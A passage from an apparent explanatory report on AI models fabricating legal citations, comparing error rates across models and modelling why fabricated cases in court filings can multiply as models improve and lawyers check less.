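| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 7 | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 5 | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| o3 | 29.8 | 32 | 34.7% | 22.8% |

*Grades are out of 100. Mentions per essay are calculated from the published totals.*

Without help, o3 wrote the best essays of the three and had by far the highest rate of false mentions. It also mentioned six times as many authorities as GPT-4o, so its essays averaged about 11 false mentions each, compared with about one for every two essays by GPT-4o. Across all three set-ups, o3 produced 80% of the false mentions, so the pooled figures mostly reflect that model.

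Some of o3's higher rate could come from citing more precedents, which the evidence suggests are harder to recall than statutes. One person did all the checking and one professor graded each subject, but the gap in false mentions is too wide for a few disputed labels to explain. Supplying the statutes lowered the rate for every model, most for Claude 3 Opus.

### How bad filings can multiply while models improve

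Charlotin's database grew about twentyfold between May 2025 and November 2026, during a period when the best models improved greatly. Both can happen at once, because the number of invented cases that reach a court depends on four things:

fabrications filed = AI-drafted filings × citations per filing × fabrication rate × share that nobody checks

Here is an invented example in which the models improve by more than 90%.

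| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Citations per filing | 8 | 15 |
| Fabrication rate | 25% | 2% |
| Share of citations that nobody checks | 20% | 50% |
| Fabrications filed | 400 | 3,000 |

The total rises more than sevenfold because the growth in the other three numbers outweighs the improvement in the model. The total can also fall again if models improve faster than use grows, which would fit the small drop in Charlotin's quarterly totals during 2026. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

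Court filings by people without lawyers and surveys about money both show that language models are widely used. Growth in court use is harder to measure because most filers never say which tools they used. The timing suggests growth, since database entries involving American lawyers rose steeply in 2025 even though the free default model of mid-2024 fabricated far fewer citations than GPT-3.5 had. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have caught more errors because they had learned what to look for. Liu and colleagues predict that use will keep growing because cheaper drafting encourages people to file more. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, which originated in the argument that more efficient steam engines would increase demand for coal.

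In the Princeton test, newer ChatGPT models **cited more cases per document** in response to the same prompts, and o3 did the same with authorities in the Japanese essays. The additional cases are often less well known, so a reader is less likely to recognise them and needs longer to find them.

**Free and older models.** The models with the highest scores are rarely the ones people can use for free. On Harvey's tasks in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the items at about $19 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met 31.1% at about two cents. Few companies would offer a model for free if each task cost them $19. Saturn's financial test found more failures among free models than paid ones. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude that error rates in legal work are "likely not improving", but only for free and low-cost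 models. They suggest that developers build citation checks into free products, have weaker models decline legal work they cannot do, or automatically switch such requests to a stronger model. The last option would help the people least able to check a citation, but the developer would have to pay for it.

Free models improve as developers replace them, so today's free version may match a paid one from a year or two ago. In the Princeton results, however, the free default model of November 2025 was worse at citations than that of August 2024, so newer free models do not necessarily make fewer errors of every kind.

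Without search, a model has to produce citations from memory, which models do poorly in *LegalCiteBench*. After the Which? test, OpenAI recommended using search, which suggests that it considers search important for accuracy. But nobody knows how many of the sanctioned filings came from a chatbot that was not searching, because most court decisions do not name the tool, and some of the tools named in the others were legal research products with their own databases.

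Lawyers who don't check citations often blame a lack of time. Growing trust in the models is another plausible reason, but there is much less evidence for it. A lawyer who checked GPT-3.5's citations would have found that about one in four was fabricated and quickly learned not to rely on it. At GPT-4o's rate of 1.23%, the same lawyer would check about 80 citations, on average, before finding the first fabrication. After several briefs with no fabrications, checking can easily seem like wasted effort.

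If lawyers check less as models improve, a better model can lead to worse filings. A lawyer who uses GPT-5.1 and checks nothing files fabrications amounting to 6.57% of the citations drafted, compared with 2.5% for one who uses GPT-3.5 and catches nine in ten of its fabrications. Researchers could test whether lawyers behave this way by giving them a series of drafts, varying the number of errors in the early ones, and counting how many planted citations they still look up in the last.
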